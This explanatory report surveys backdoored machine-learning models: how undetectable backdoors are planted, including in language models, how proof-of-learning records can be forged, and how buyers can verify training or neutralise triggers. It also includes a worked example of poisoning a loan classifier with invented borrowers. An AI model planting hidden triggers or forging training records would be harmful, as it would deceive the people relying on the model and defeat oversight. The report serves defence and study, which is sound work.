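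This disguise is stronger than those of 2022. The backdoored weights are so close to untampered ones in total variation distance that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Such a tester could find z, but this would not prove tampering, because ordinary random matrices of this shape almost always have such a list too. No efficient method is known for finding one. The dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in having picked z before drawing the matrix.

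In experiments with n = 100 and m between 10 and 30, the key also gave a much shorter Az than search did. The planted list gave a length of a few ten-billionths, while the best list that three search methods could find without the key gave a length between 0.03 and 0.13.

But this backdoor makes different inputs look alike, which isn't what Snoogle sells. If the classifier refused a customer's application, it would refuse it again after the customer added z. The backdoor also requires that the inputs be whole numbers and that the later layers not stretch or squeeze distances too much. The second requirement excludes most classifiers, because they squeeze many numbers into a few at the end. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network they trained to convert pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison.

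The size of the network also matters. A tester who adds up the squares of the first layer's weights gains an advantage on the order of √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to that layer and m is the number of outputs. This advantage is tiny only if m is much smaller than n. The clothing network's first layer goes from 784 numbers to 256, and √(256/784) is about 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance at that size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for future work.

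*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a way to plant a backdoor in an ordinary image classifier after it has been trained, by adding a faint signal to its last layers and covering the signal with random noise. On one standard image collection, the trigger worked at least 93 per cent of the time, while three published scanners, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 in detecting the backdoor. The paper also gives a proof, based on sparse PCA, that no efficient tester can tell the backdoored network from a clean one.

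Eggen and colleagues dispute the proof's definition of "clean". The proof compares the backdoored network with the original network plus similar noise, but ordinary training doesn't produce networks with such noise. Choudhary and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that the noisy network gives the same answers as the original and contains no planted trigger, so a fair detector shouldn't reject it.

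Despite that defence, the bank can reject a classifier with unexplained noise in its weights, even if the noise is harmless, because it only has to decide whether to use the classifier, not prove Snoogle guilty. If the bank knew how accurate the original network was, it might also notice the attack's effect on accuracy, a drop that ranged from 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

Eggen and colleagues' own attack creates a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tried it on two image models, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, and none of five defences neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. To detect the backdoor from the weights, a tester would have to distinguish two distributions that nobody can write down, which they conjecture is infeasible in practice. They have not proved this, and the 2022 definitions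 were supposed to improve on evidence such as surviving five defences.

In the work closest to the software company's case, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into language models in 2024. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can trigger the resulting backdoor without the key, even with the weights. The construction isn't fully undetectable, because an engineer who reads the weights might find the mechanism, but prompting the model would not reveal what the mechanism does.

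### Whether the key gives Snoogle any advantage

Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the objection that someone without the key to the Fourier-feature backdoor can efficiently find alterations that work better than Snoogle's. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key allows much smaller changes than an outsider would need.

The proof of undetectability still holds despite this objection, but it implies that the bank should worry about honest classifiers too. Whether an alteration works is easy to check, so if outsiders could find good alterations only for backdoored classifiers, their success would reveal which classifiers were backdoored. Undetectability rules this out, so the outsiders' method must also work on honest classifiers. A Fourier-feature classifier is then unsafe against any applicant who can study it, whoever trained it. The result still shows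 that weights can contain a secret that no efficient inspector can find, but in this case Snoogle gains little by tampering.

### The assumptions in December 2026

Each of these proofs shows that nobody can detect the backdoor if a particular problem is hard. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by unreleased Claude models. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption faster. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the affected problems are variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are related to two of the new encryption standards.

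The algorithm outperforms earlier methods only at sizes far larger than those in use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a review group of 21 researchers estimated how many quantum operations the algorithm would need to break today's encryption, and the number is at least 302 digits long. The group also expects the attack to improve. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The other three papers support this view.

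The backdoor proofs rely on unstructured lattices, because Bruna and colleagues' result is about arbitrary lattices. The news therefore makes the assumption slightly more credible for Snoogle's Fourier-feature classifier. Collins and colleagues mention a later result that also bases the problem's difficulty on that of lattice problems for ordinary computers. If that result holds, even a quantum attack on unstructured lattices would help only inspectors who had a suitable quantum computer.

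Experts disagree about how reassuring this is. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper, called the new attack "very, very theoretical" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told NPR that this is a period of "enormous volatility for cryptography".

The ReLU backdoor and Choudhary and colleagues' proof rest on the planted clique conjecture, which does not involve lattices. If any two people in a population of a million know each other with probability one half, the largest group in which everyone knows everyone else will have about 33 members. If somebody secretly introduces the members of a larger group to one another, searching all possible groups would find them but take far too long. Known efficient methods work only if the planted group is at least some fixed fraction of the square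 root of the population, which is 1,000 here.

Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, lowered that fraction from 0.61 to 0.33 of the square root with one of their fast methods. After decades of work, no known fast method finds groups that grow more slowly than the square root, and several broad families of algorithm provably fail on them. This is good evidence for the conjecture, though a fast method outside those families could still refute it.

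If one of these assumptions fails, backdoors that depend on it may become detectable in files people already have. This is another reason for the bank to keep every version of the classifier Snoogle delivers.

### What is impossible, and for whom

| Backdoor | Models | Tester it defeats | Undetectable if | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature | Query access | One-way functions exist | The weights show the signature check |
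| Fourier features | One layer of untrained random features | Weight access | Lattice problems are hard | Outsiders can do better without the key |
| Random ReLU | One layer of untrained random units | Weight access | The planted clique conjecture is true | A tester keeps a small advantage |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Weight access and unlimited computing | No assumption needed | Makes inputs look alike instead of flipping decisions |
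| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished image classifiers | Weight access | The planted clique conjecture is true | The "clean" model contains added noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer | None proved | Their own conjecture is true | No proof |

If the bank has only query access, it can't rule out a backdoor in any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, no matter how many applications it tries or how cleverly it chooses them. This is the broadest of the results and rests on the safest assumption.

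If the bank has the weights, the proof that inspection can't detect tampering applies to far fewer models. It covers only classifiers built on untrained random features, which the bank can refuse to buy. For an ordinary network, in which training adjusts every layer, nobody has proved that inspection must fail or found a method that provably succeeds. The proofs also assume large inputs. If a loan application becomes a list of thirty numbers, Snoogle's key has at most thirty entries, and an ordinary computer can easily solve lattice problems of that size.

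None of the weight-access proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way, so they don't show that scanning the software company's model is pointless. An attacker who fine-tunes a popular model for $100 is unlikely to use any of these constructions, and a scanner may well catch a cruder backdoor. But the company can't expect a scanner to work on every possible model, because detection is provably infeasible for some of them.

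The Fourier-feature and ReLU backdoors work only if Snoogle chooses the random numbers itself. The bank cannot exploit this weakness by inspecting the finished file, but if it supplied the numbers and could check that Snoogle had used them, Snoogle would have nowhere to put the key.

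## Verifying how the model was trained

Snoogle could give the bank everything it used to train the loan classifier: the data, the code, the settings and the seed, which is the number a program starts from to generate all its random numbers. The bank could then run the training again and compare the result with the file it received. Retraining is the simplest way to check how a model was trained, but repeating the same training often produces different weights.

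### Why honest runs disagree

Computers store most numbers approximately and round the result of nearly every calculation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training involves a vast number of these sums. As *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains, a graphics processor may split one sum across thousands of parallel lanes while an ordinary processor adds from start to end, so the two round differently. Results can vary even on one machine. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, attribute this to software that times several versions of an operation just before using it and picks the fastest.

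The differences are tiny at first, but training amplifies them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a very different final model. So a mismatch between the bank's hash and Snoogle's wouldn't show that Snoogle had cheated. The bank could compare the two models' test scores instead, but a backdoored classifier would pass that comparison.

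Developers can remove the variation by fixing the order of every operation, but this can slow the computation. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites one such fix, for running language models, that reduced the speed of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in a neural network, by about 20 per cent. But it also reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a training method that gives identical results, bit for bit, on AMD and NVIDIA processors and is often faster than training in a common 16-bit format. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a way to reproduce a graphics processor's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor without changing the original training software, provided the checker knows which graphics processor the trainer used.

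With methods like these, a single differing bit shows that one of the runs departed from the agreed procedure. Retraining still takes as much computation as the original training did. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government that checked every model this way would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. But the bank could probably retrain its loan classifier on an office computer. It could then use its own copy instead of Snoogle's, which would be more useful than comparing the two.

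### Thompson's compiler

Software engineers have a similar check, the reproducible build. Several people independently compile the same source code into a runnable program and confirm that they all get the same file. If someone has tampered with the published program, it won't match. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) contrasts this with machine learning, where nobody can reconstruct a model's history by running the training again, so the developer's record is the only authoritative one. Exact training methods weaken that contrast, but only for developers who adopt them before training starts.

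Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed in the 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that matching files can all be compromised. He described a compiler with two hidden alterations. When it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it put both alterations into the new compiler. An engineer could read all the source code for both programs and find nothing wrong, yet everyone who used that compiler would get the same compromised login program.

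A base model can introduce a backdoor, as Thompson's compiler did. If a firm fine-tunes a published coding model that already contains a backdoor, the software company will reproduce the backdoor when it repeats the fine-tuning exactly. Training software can also introduce a backdoor. One defence against Thompson's trick is to compile the source code with a second, unrelated compiler. Similarly, the bank can retrain the model with software that didn't come from Snoogle.

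### Checkpoints as evidence

When full retraining costs too much, the trainer can keep records that let someone else re-run small parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a record, designed to let developers prove that a stolen model was theirs and to let companies check training done for them on other people's computers.

At each step of training, the trainer takes a small batch of examples and calculates

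Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ, Bₜ).

Wₜ is the list of weights before the step, and L is the model's average error on the batch Bₜ. The gradient ∇L gives how fast the error grows as each weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Every k steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights. The trainer also records the settings, a list of the examples in each batch, and the hashes of those examples, then signs the whole record.

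The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the stated distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs a record of its own. The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, starts from the first of each pair, runs the k steps on the recorded batches, and compares the result W′ with the second checkpoint W. The segment passes if

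‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ.

Rounding differences grow little over k steps, so the tolerance δ can be small. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest changes in each pass through the data, where Jia and colleagues expected forgeries to appear.

The designers of proof-of-learning argued that forging a record of the training steps would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included most of those designers, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it could take far less. A forger can keep false steps within the margin allowed for rounding and can influence which steps the verifier checks. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves.

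A trainer could also keep the real checkpoints but falsify the data record, replacing a batch with different examples that would have produced almost the same step. Suliman and colleagues found that existing methods for doing this leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors in honest training. A verifier who measures the rounding errors first and sets the tolerance δ to match will catch these substitutions. But *Hawkeye* warns that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes within any tolerance the verifier allows. Exact replay removes this margin by letting the verifier set δ to zero.

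### A seed made from the data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call proof-of-training-data. A forger shouldn't be able to pass off a false dataset even with more computing power than the original training took. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and must have made the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the trainer picks, which allows several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. This prevents forgeries that depend on examples crafted to push the weights in a chosen direction. Changing one bit of one example reshuffles the whole order, so the forger can't know what the weights will be when a given example comes up.

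The verifier then checks whether the checkpoints fit that order. Models briefly memorise what they have just seen, and Choi and colleagues measure this for an example d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on d.

M jumps just after the model trains on d and then fades, but an invented checkpoint doesn't show this jump. The verifier needs to test only about 1 per cent of the examples in each segment, which takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The verifier can then re-run any segment that looks suspicious.

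Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps of its 18,000-step training run. The tests exposed a record that joined two separate runs and another that contained invented checkpoints. When the trainer secretly added text, the memorisation test missed it, because a verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. Re-running the affected segment of training did reveal the extra text, even when it made up only 5 per cent of the data in that segment. But 5 per cent was about 25 million tokens, and 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small edits to the weights.

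Exact replay would reveal even one extra document, but only if the verifier re-runs the segment that contains it. If the document is in one of 100 segments and the verifier re-runs five at random, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, the verifier would have to re-run 95 segments.

### Sharing the work of replay

In September 2026, Open-1B's developers published a program that lets anyone check any step of the small language model's main training run, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware such as a laptop with an Apple processor. Users could therefore divide the work. If 300 of them each re-ran a random 1 per cent of the steps, together they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding any given false step.

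Storing every checkpoint of a large model takes a lot of space. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by having the trainer publish one hash that commits it to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. The trainer then keeps only the segments that the verifier draws for checking. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses sealed records and selective replay to audit a firm that fine-tunes language models for others. The auditor sees the checkpoints and batches for the segments it replays, and needs compatible hardware and software.

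A customer could also hire two trainers and compare their results. If the results differ, a referee can settle the disagreement using a method described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). Each trainer commits to the state of its calculation after every step. The referee compares the two states at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of a million steps, the referee needs about 20 comparisons to find the first step on which the trainers disagree, and has to run only that step. A system called Verde applies this method to machine learning, using software that makes the results identical on different hardware. The method requires at least one honest trainer. Allen and colleagues judge that verifiable training still lags far behind what the most advanced models would need.

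### Proving a step without showing it

All these methods require the trainer to show somebody the data and weights. Snoogle might refuse, for instance because it trained the classifier partly on other lenders' confidential records. It could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write the statement to be proved as

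C_D = Com(D; ρ), C_M = Com(M; r) and M = Train(D).

Com produces a commitment, and the random numbers ρ and r keep its contents hidden. In words, the trainer knows a dataset D and a model M that match two published commitments, and running the procedure Train on D produces M.

A single gradient step shows how such a proof can work. A model might have weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3, and an applicant might have x₁ = 4, x₂ = 2 and a right answer of y = 1. The model's score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4, so the error e is 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. If the loss is ½e², the gradient is ex₁ = 1.6 for the first weight and ex₂ = 0.8 for the second. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the new weights are 0.34 and −0.38.

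Snoogle has already committed to the old weights and the applicant's data. It now commits to the error e and the new weights w₁′ and w₂′ as well, and has to prove three equations without revealing the numbers in them:

e = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − y

w₁′ = w₁ − ηex₁

w₂′ = w₂ − ηex₂

These proofs use whole numbers, so Snoogle first scales everything up, turning 0.34 into 340, for example. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number p, as hours do at 12. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the differences between the two sides of each equation, which should all be zero. The bank picks a random number z, and the two parties check that

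E₁ + zE₂ + z²E₃ = 0.

If any of the equations is false, at most two values of z can make this total zero, so Snoogle passes the check with a probability of at most 2/p. For p near 2⁶¹, that is about one in 10¹⁸. The commitments let the parties do this arithmetic on hidden numbers, so the bank learns only whether the total is zero.

The next step starts from the committed new weights, and the weights after the last step must match C_M. A real system must also prove that the trainer rounded correctly and that no number wrapped around when it shouldn't have. Melissaris and colleagues show that in an earlier method of comparing two hidden numbers, a cheat could exploit wrapping to reverse the result and get a false model accepted.

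### What three systems prove

Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) proves complete gradient steps for a neural network. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image network. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving such a network's training step by step, over 150 passes through the data, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

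ZKBoost is fast enough for the bank to use. It proves training for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The proof starts from each finished tree and shows that every split was the best one available, given the committed data, without repeating the search that built the tree. Melissaris and colleagues tested it on records of about 30,000 credit card customers to predict who would default. The accuracy of their whole-number version of XGBoost was within 1 per cent of the standard version's. However, the proof is a live exchange that convinces only the party taking part, so a regulator who wanted the same assurance would have to go through the exchange too.

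zkLLMPoT presents itself as a proof of training for large language models, but it doesn't prove any training steps. The developer commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses some texts, which both parties can see. The developer proves what score the committed weights reach on those texts. Neither the training data nor the training procedure is part of the proof, so it is really a proof about performance, and a backdoored model with a good score would pass. Liang and colleagues say themselves that the certificate isn't a broader guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. They also got their proving times by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on made-up numbers, not by timing a complete proof for a real model.

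| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Image network with 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds per training step | 1.63 MB | The trainer carried out the gradient steps correctly on the committed data |
| ZKBoost (2026) | 100 trees, each up to five levels deep | 22 minutes on a fast local network, 38 on a slower connection | No separate file; the parties exchange 61 GB | The committed trees are what XGBoost produces from the committed data |
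| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds (131 seconds for 13 billion weights) | 17 to 20 MB | The committed weights reach a stated score on texts the auditor chose |

The software company doesn't need zkLLMPoT because it has the weights and can run the test itself. The bank doesn't need ZKBoost either if it has all the data, since rerunning XGBoost on 30,000 records is much quicker than a 22-minute proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra computation when the trainer has a good reason to keep the data or the model secret.

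### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose Snoogle adds 200 invented borrowers to the training data, all with addresses in one postcode and perfect repayment records. XGBoost may well learn to favour that postcode, and an accomplice can then get a loan by giving an address there. Snoogle's proof would still be valid, because the classifier is what XGBoost produces from the committed data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states, "Verification of training is hollow without credible claims about the data". Tan, Gascón and colleagues note that research on proofs of training generally assumes the committed data are authentic. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining their proof with another showing that the data came from approved sources. That would keep out Snoogle's invented borrowers, but not false records already added to an approved source.

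The training procedure may also be bad. Train is whatever program the two parties specify, and if Snoogle wrote it, a few lines of it could reward the model for obeying a trigger. Snoogle could then truthfully prove that it had run the program. Even if nobody tampered with the program or the data, the model may still learn a shortcut.

The random numbers used in training are a separate problem, because a trainer can plant a random-weight backdoor by altering them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

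The bank and Snoogle could also generate a seed jointly. Snoogle picks a random number *a* and sends the bank a commitment to it. The bank replies with its own random number *b*. Snoogle then reveals *a*, the bank checks it against the commitment, and both use *a* + *b* as the seed, wrapping around at an agreed limit. Neither can steer the total, because Snoogle has to fix *a* before it sees *b*, and the bank chooses *b* without knowing *a*. Snoogle can still refuse to reveal *a* if it dislikes the result, so the bank should treat a refusal as a failed check.

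The seed in Choi and colleagues' scheme comes from the data, but the trainer picks the number r, which has about four billion possible values. Four billion is far too few for Snoogle to find, by chance, random numbers that fit a secret key, but Snoogle could still run the training several times with different values of r and deliver the version it liked best. The bank can prevent this by choosing r. It could also avoid the problem with a training procedure that uses no random numbers, such as the version of XGBoost in ZKBoost.

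According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a more serious limit is that these remedies work only when the customer knows what training it wants and is buying only computing power. Many customers also buy expertise, so the supplier decides which data to collect, which fields to use and how to train. The customer then has no independently agreed procedure to check the supplier's work against. The researchers leave that case to future work.

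### What the bank should demand

The bank's contract should require Snoogle to deliver not just the finished classifier but also the training data, the training program, the settings and the exact versions of all the software. The program should be a standard public one with as few additions as possible, and it should give the same result, bit for bit, on the bank's own machines. The bank, or a second firm with no ties to Snoogle, would then retrain the classifier, and the bank would use the retrained copy.

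If the training needs random numbers, Snoogle should commit to the data and the program before the bank sends it a seed. Otherwise, Snoogle could choose data to suit the seed. A public random-number generator would turn the seed into all the random numbers the training uses. Retraining from the same seed would show whether Snoogle had used it.

If Snoogle won't hand over other lenders' records, the bank should demand a zero-knowledge proof of training and act as the verifier. Each lender should sign a commitment to its own records so that Snoogle can't add borrowers. The bank should also compare the classifier it deploys with the committed model. The contract should count an unfinished proof or a missing record as a failed check, because a supplier about to be caught could otherwise quit before failing. Snoogle should have to keep its records while the bank uses the classifier and for some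 years afterward, because a fault in the loans may take that long to appear.

The bank still needs an independent specialist to review the recipe and ask Snoogle to justify every field, every cleaning step and every record that didn't come from the bank. This is much easier than inspecting finished weights, because a person can read the program and query the records. But the specialist could still miss a few well-made false borrowers among 30,000.

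The software company can't negotiate with a developer that gives its model away. It could choose a model whose training run anyone can replay, but Open-1B is probably too small for the company's work. The company has more influence over a firm it pays to fine-tune a model. It can give that firm a signed base model and ask for the same records and control over the seed that the bank should demand. It could then rule out any training the firm didn't disclose by replaying all of the fine-tuning, but a backdoor already in the base model could still be there.

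## Relying on a model without knowing whether it was tampered with

A user who can't rule out a backdoor may still be able to make it harmless without finding out whether it existed, an approach known as mitigation without detection. Or Zamir, who helped prove in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, compares it to washing one's hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) examines when this approach can work for a machine learning model.

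### A faulty adding program

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s, which is to correct a mostly reliable program by asking it other questions. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping around at 100, so that 60 + 50 gives 10. It is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. It always gives the same answer to the same question, so asking again doesn't help. To find 38 + 45, the user instead picks a random number, say 71, and makes three calls:

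38 + 71 = 9

45 − 71 = 74

9 + 74 = 83

The 71 cancels out, so 83 is also the answer to 38 + 45. The user repeats this with a new random number each time and takes the majority answer.

A round is sure to be right if all three calls are right, which has a probability of 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. That is worse than the program's own 85 per cent, but each round uses a new random number, so a repeated round can succeed where an earlier one failed, while a direct call on a pair the program gets wrong fails every time. The majority of 11 rounds is right about 78 per cent of the time, the majority of 51 about 95 per cent, and the majority of 101 about 99 per cent. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the failed rounds give the same wrong answer. If the wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer after 11 rounds is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

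This works because the errors fall at random. An attacker could instead make the program wrong on every sum that starts with 38. Only one sum in a hundred does, so the program's accuracy would hardly change, but the first call in every round starts with 38 and would always fail. To be safe against an attacker, the input to each call, taken alone, must look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs. The attacker then can't corrupt the answers to many of these calls without also lowering the test score.

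### Taking away the attacker's choice

Many classifiers would pass the bank's accuracy test, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious choice among them. The definition covers both altered applications like those Snoogle sells and a secret list of people the classifier always approves.

Their remedy is a mitigator, a program that queries the suspect model and may also use fresh examples with true answers. Let G be the probability distribution of the mitigator's output. The mitigator is secure if there is a clean distribution G₀, which depends only on the real population, such that

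TV(G, G₀) ≤ a negligible amount

for every sufficiently accurate model the supplier might deliver. TV is the total variation distance, so the output is practically the same whichever of those models it was. Snoogle can still choose which classifier to deliver, but the choice no longer affects anyone's loan.

The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate, which the bank can test, and the true answers to follow a certain kind of pattern, which the bank may have to assume. Snoogle can put anything into the classifier, but it can't affect whether that assumption is true, because it doesn't decide which borrowers repay. The guarantee therefore holds even against an undetectable backdoor. It would not hold against borrowers who repay a series of small loans to create a false pattern, because they change the outcomes themselves.

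Every mitigator needs some assumption of this kind. If the true answers followed no pattern, a mitigator could learn nothing about this applicant from the model's answers about others, and cleaning the model would take about as much data as training a new one.

### Cleaning a whole classifier

One suitable pattern involves rules about yes-or-no fields, with each field xᵢ coded as +1 or −1. Any such rule is a sum with one term for each set S of fields:

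f(x) = Σ c(S) · (the product of xᵢ over the fields in S).

The numbers c(S) are the rule's Fourier coefficients. A rule is Fourier-heavy if every coefficient is either zero or at least some size τ. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of these three conditions hold" is

f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

so its τ is ½.

If someone alters a classifier, the squares of the changes in its coefficients add up to the average squared change in its output. An attacker who alters few answers therefore can't move any coefficient far, so large coefficients stay large and zero coefficients stay close to zero. The mitigator queries the suspect classifier, using the fast Goldreich–Levin algorithm, to find which sets of fields have large coefficients. It then discards the classifier and estimates those coefficients from true examples. Every sufficiently accurate classifier leads to practically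 the same result, so the attacker's choice of classifier has almost no effect on it.

For yes-or-no decisions, the theorem allows the model an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which for the two-out-of-three rule is one application in 576. Actual repayments would have to fit the rule just as closely, and every combination of fields would have to be equally common. A classifier that gets 5 per cent of applications wrong makes almost thirty times as many errors as the theorem allows.

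### Cleaning one prediction at a time

If the model predicts a number, such as the expected loss on a loan, and the true figure is close to a linear function of the applicant's details, the bank can clean each prediction separately. It picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one, gets the model's predictions for both, and extends the trend to the real application. If the two are two and three steps away and their predictions are 700 and 900, the predicted loss rises by 200 per step, so the clean prediction is 700 − 400 = 300. The bank doesn't use the model's own prediction for the real application. It repeats this with new pairs and takes the median, so a few corrupted predictions do no harm.

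The two applications have to be chosen carefully. Suppose ordinary applications fill a 30-dimensional ball, with one dimension for each numerical field and the real application at the centre. Only about one point in a billion lies within half a radius of the centre, but a point chosen evenly along a line from the centre to the edge falls there half the time. An attacker could corrupt that tiny region without affecting the test score. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues devised a sampling method in which each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ball.

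Extending a line also magnifies errors. If the two predictions in the example could each be off by up to 10, the result could be off by up to 50. The error grows roughly in proportion to the number of fields n. The same method works for polynomials of degree d if the mitigator uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two, but the error then grows much faster.

| Pattern in the true answers | What the mitigator produces | True examples it needs | Price |
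|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier-heavy rule | A clean classifier | Some, more if τ is small | The suspect may err on at most (τ/12)² of inputs |
| Linear function of n fields | One clean prediction | None | Errors grow about n-fold |
| Polynomial of degree d | One clean prediction | None | Errors grow about (nd²)^d-fold |

For 30 fields and degree 2, the last formula gives 14,400, ignoring a constant factor. A second method for linear functions keeps the growth in error below n-fold, but it requires some true examples with random noise that no attacker controls.

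The bank would gain little from this method. If losses were close to linear in 30 fields, it could fit its own formula to a few thousand past loans and do without Snoogle. The method saves much effort only when true examples are scarce. It doesn't yet help the software company, because nobody knows how to combine a model's answers to random programming tasks into the answer to a particular one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and list the search for broader patterns that occur in real data as a main direction for future work.

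### Noise, pruning and retraining

Randomised smoothing is an older and more practical defence that also wraps the model in a procedure. It makes many copies of an input, adds a little random noise to each, and takes the majority of the model's answers. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues gave it a firm guarantee in 2019. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a yes-or-no classifier gives the majority answer to a share p of noisy copies, then no change to the input smaller than

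σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.84 the limit is about σ, and for p = 0.98 about 2σ.

Smoothing was designed for models that were trained honestly but can give wrong answers when an input changes slightly. It assumes that the model answers correctly for most inputs close to the real one, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer can easily make this false. Snoogle could train the classifier to approve every application that resembles a favoured customer's. The classifier would then approve all the noisy copies too, and the guarantee would only confirm that the wrong answer is stable. Corrupting one small neighbourhood has no visible effect on accuracy because the population is large. The researchers' own method avoids this weakness by querying the model on inputs spread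 over the whole population.

Smoothing is more useful against triggers that depend on exact details, and the bank can get much of that benefit without adding noise. Before passing an application to the classifier, it could round every amount to the nearest hundred, so that 20,013 becomes 20,000, and write every address in one standard format. Snoogle could try to hide its trigger in the remaining details, but a strictly formatted form may have no room for a signature. The bank would have to retest the classifier's accuracy on the simplified applications. Rounding also wouldn't remove a secret list of favoured names from the classifier.

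Pruning changes the model instead of the input. The user runs ordinary examples through the network, deletes the neurons that rarely activate, and often fine-tunes the model afterwards to restore lost accuracy. This should work against an attack like Lazarus, which uses those neurons. But an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs also use, so that deleting them would damage the model. Fine-tuning alone has often failed to remove deliberately trained backdoors, and complete removal was still an unsolved problem when the TrojAI programme ended. Pruning and fine-tuning are easy enough to try, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether they worked.

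### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender might find it easier to judge a particular input than a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from some class. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class that differs from f on x*, but differs with probability at most ε on an input drawn from the distribution. The defender receives either f with a randomly drawn input or f* with x*, and must say which pair it received.

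The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could reverse the roles of the two functions, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original. The game fits the case where a customer bribes Snoogle to approve an application that is already written, but not Snoogle's main business, where Snoogle designs the trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the opposite choice, letting the attacker pick the input and nature pick the true answers.

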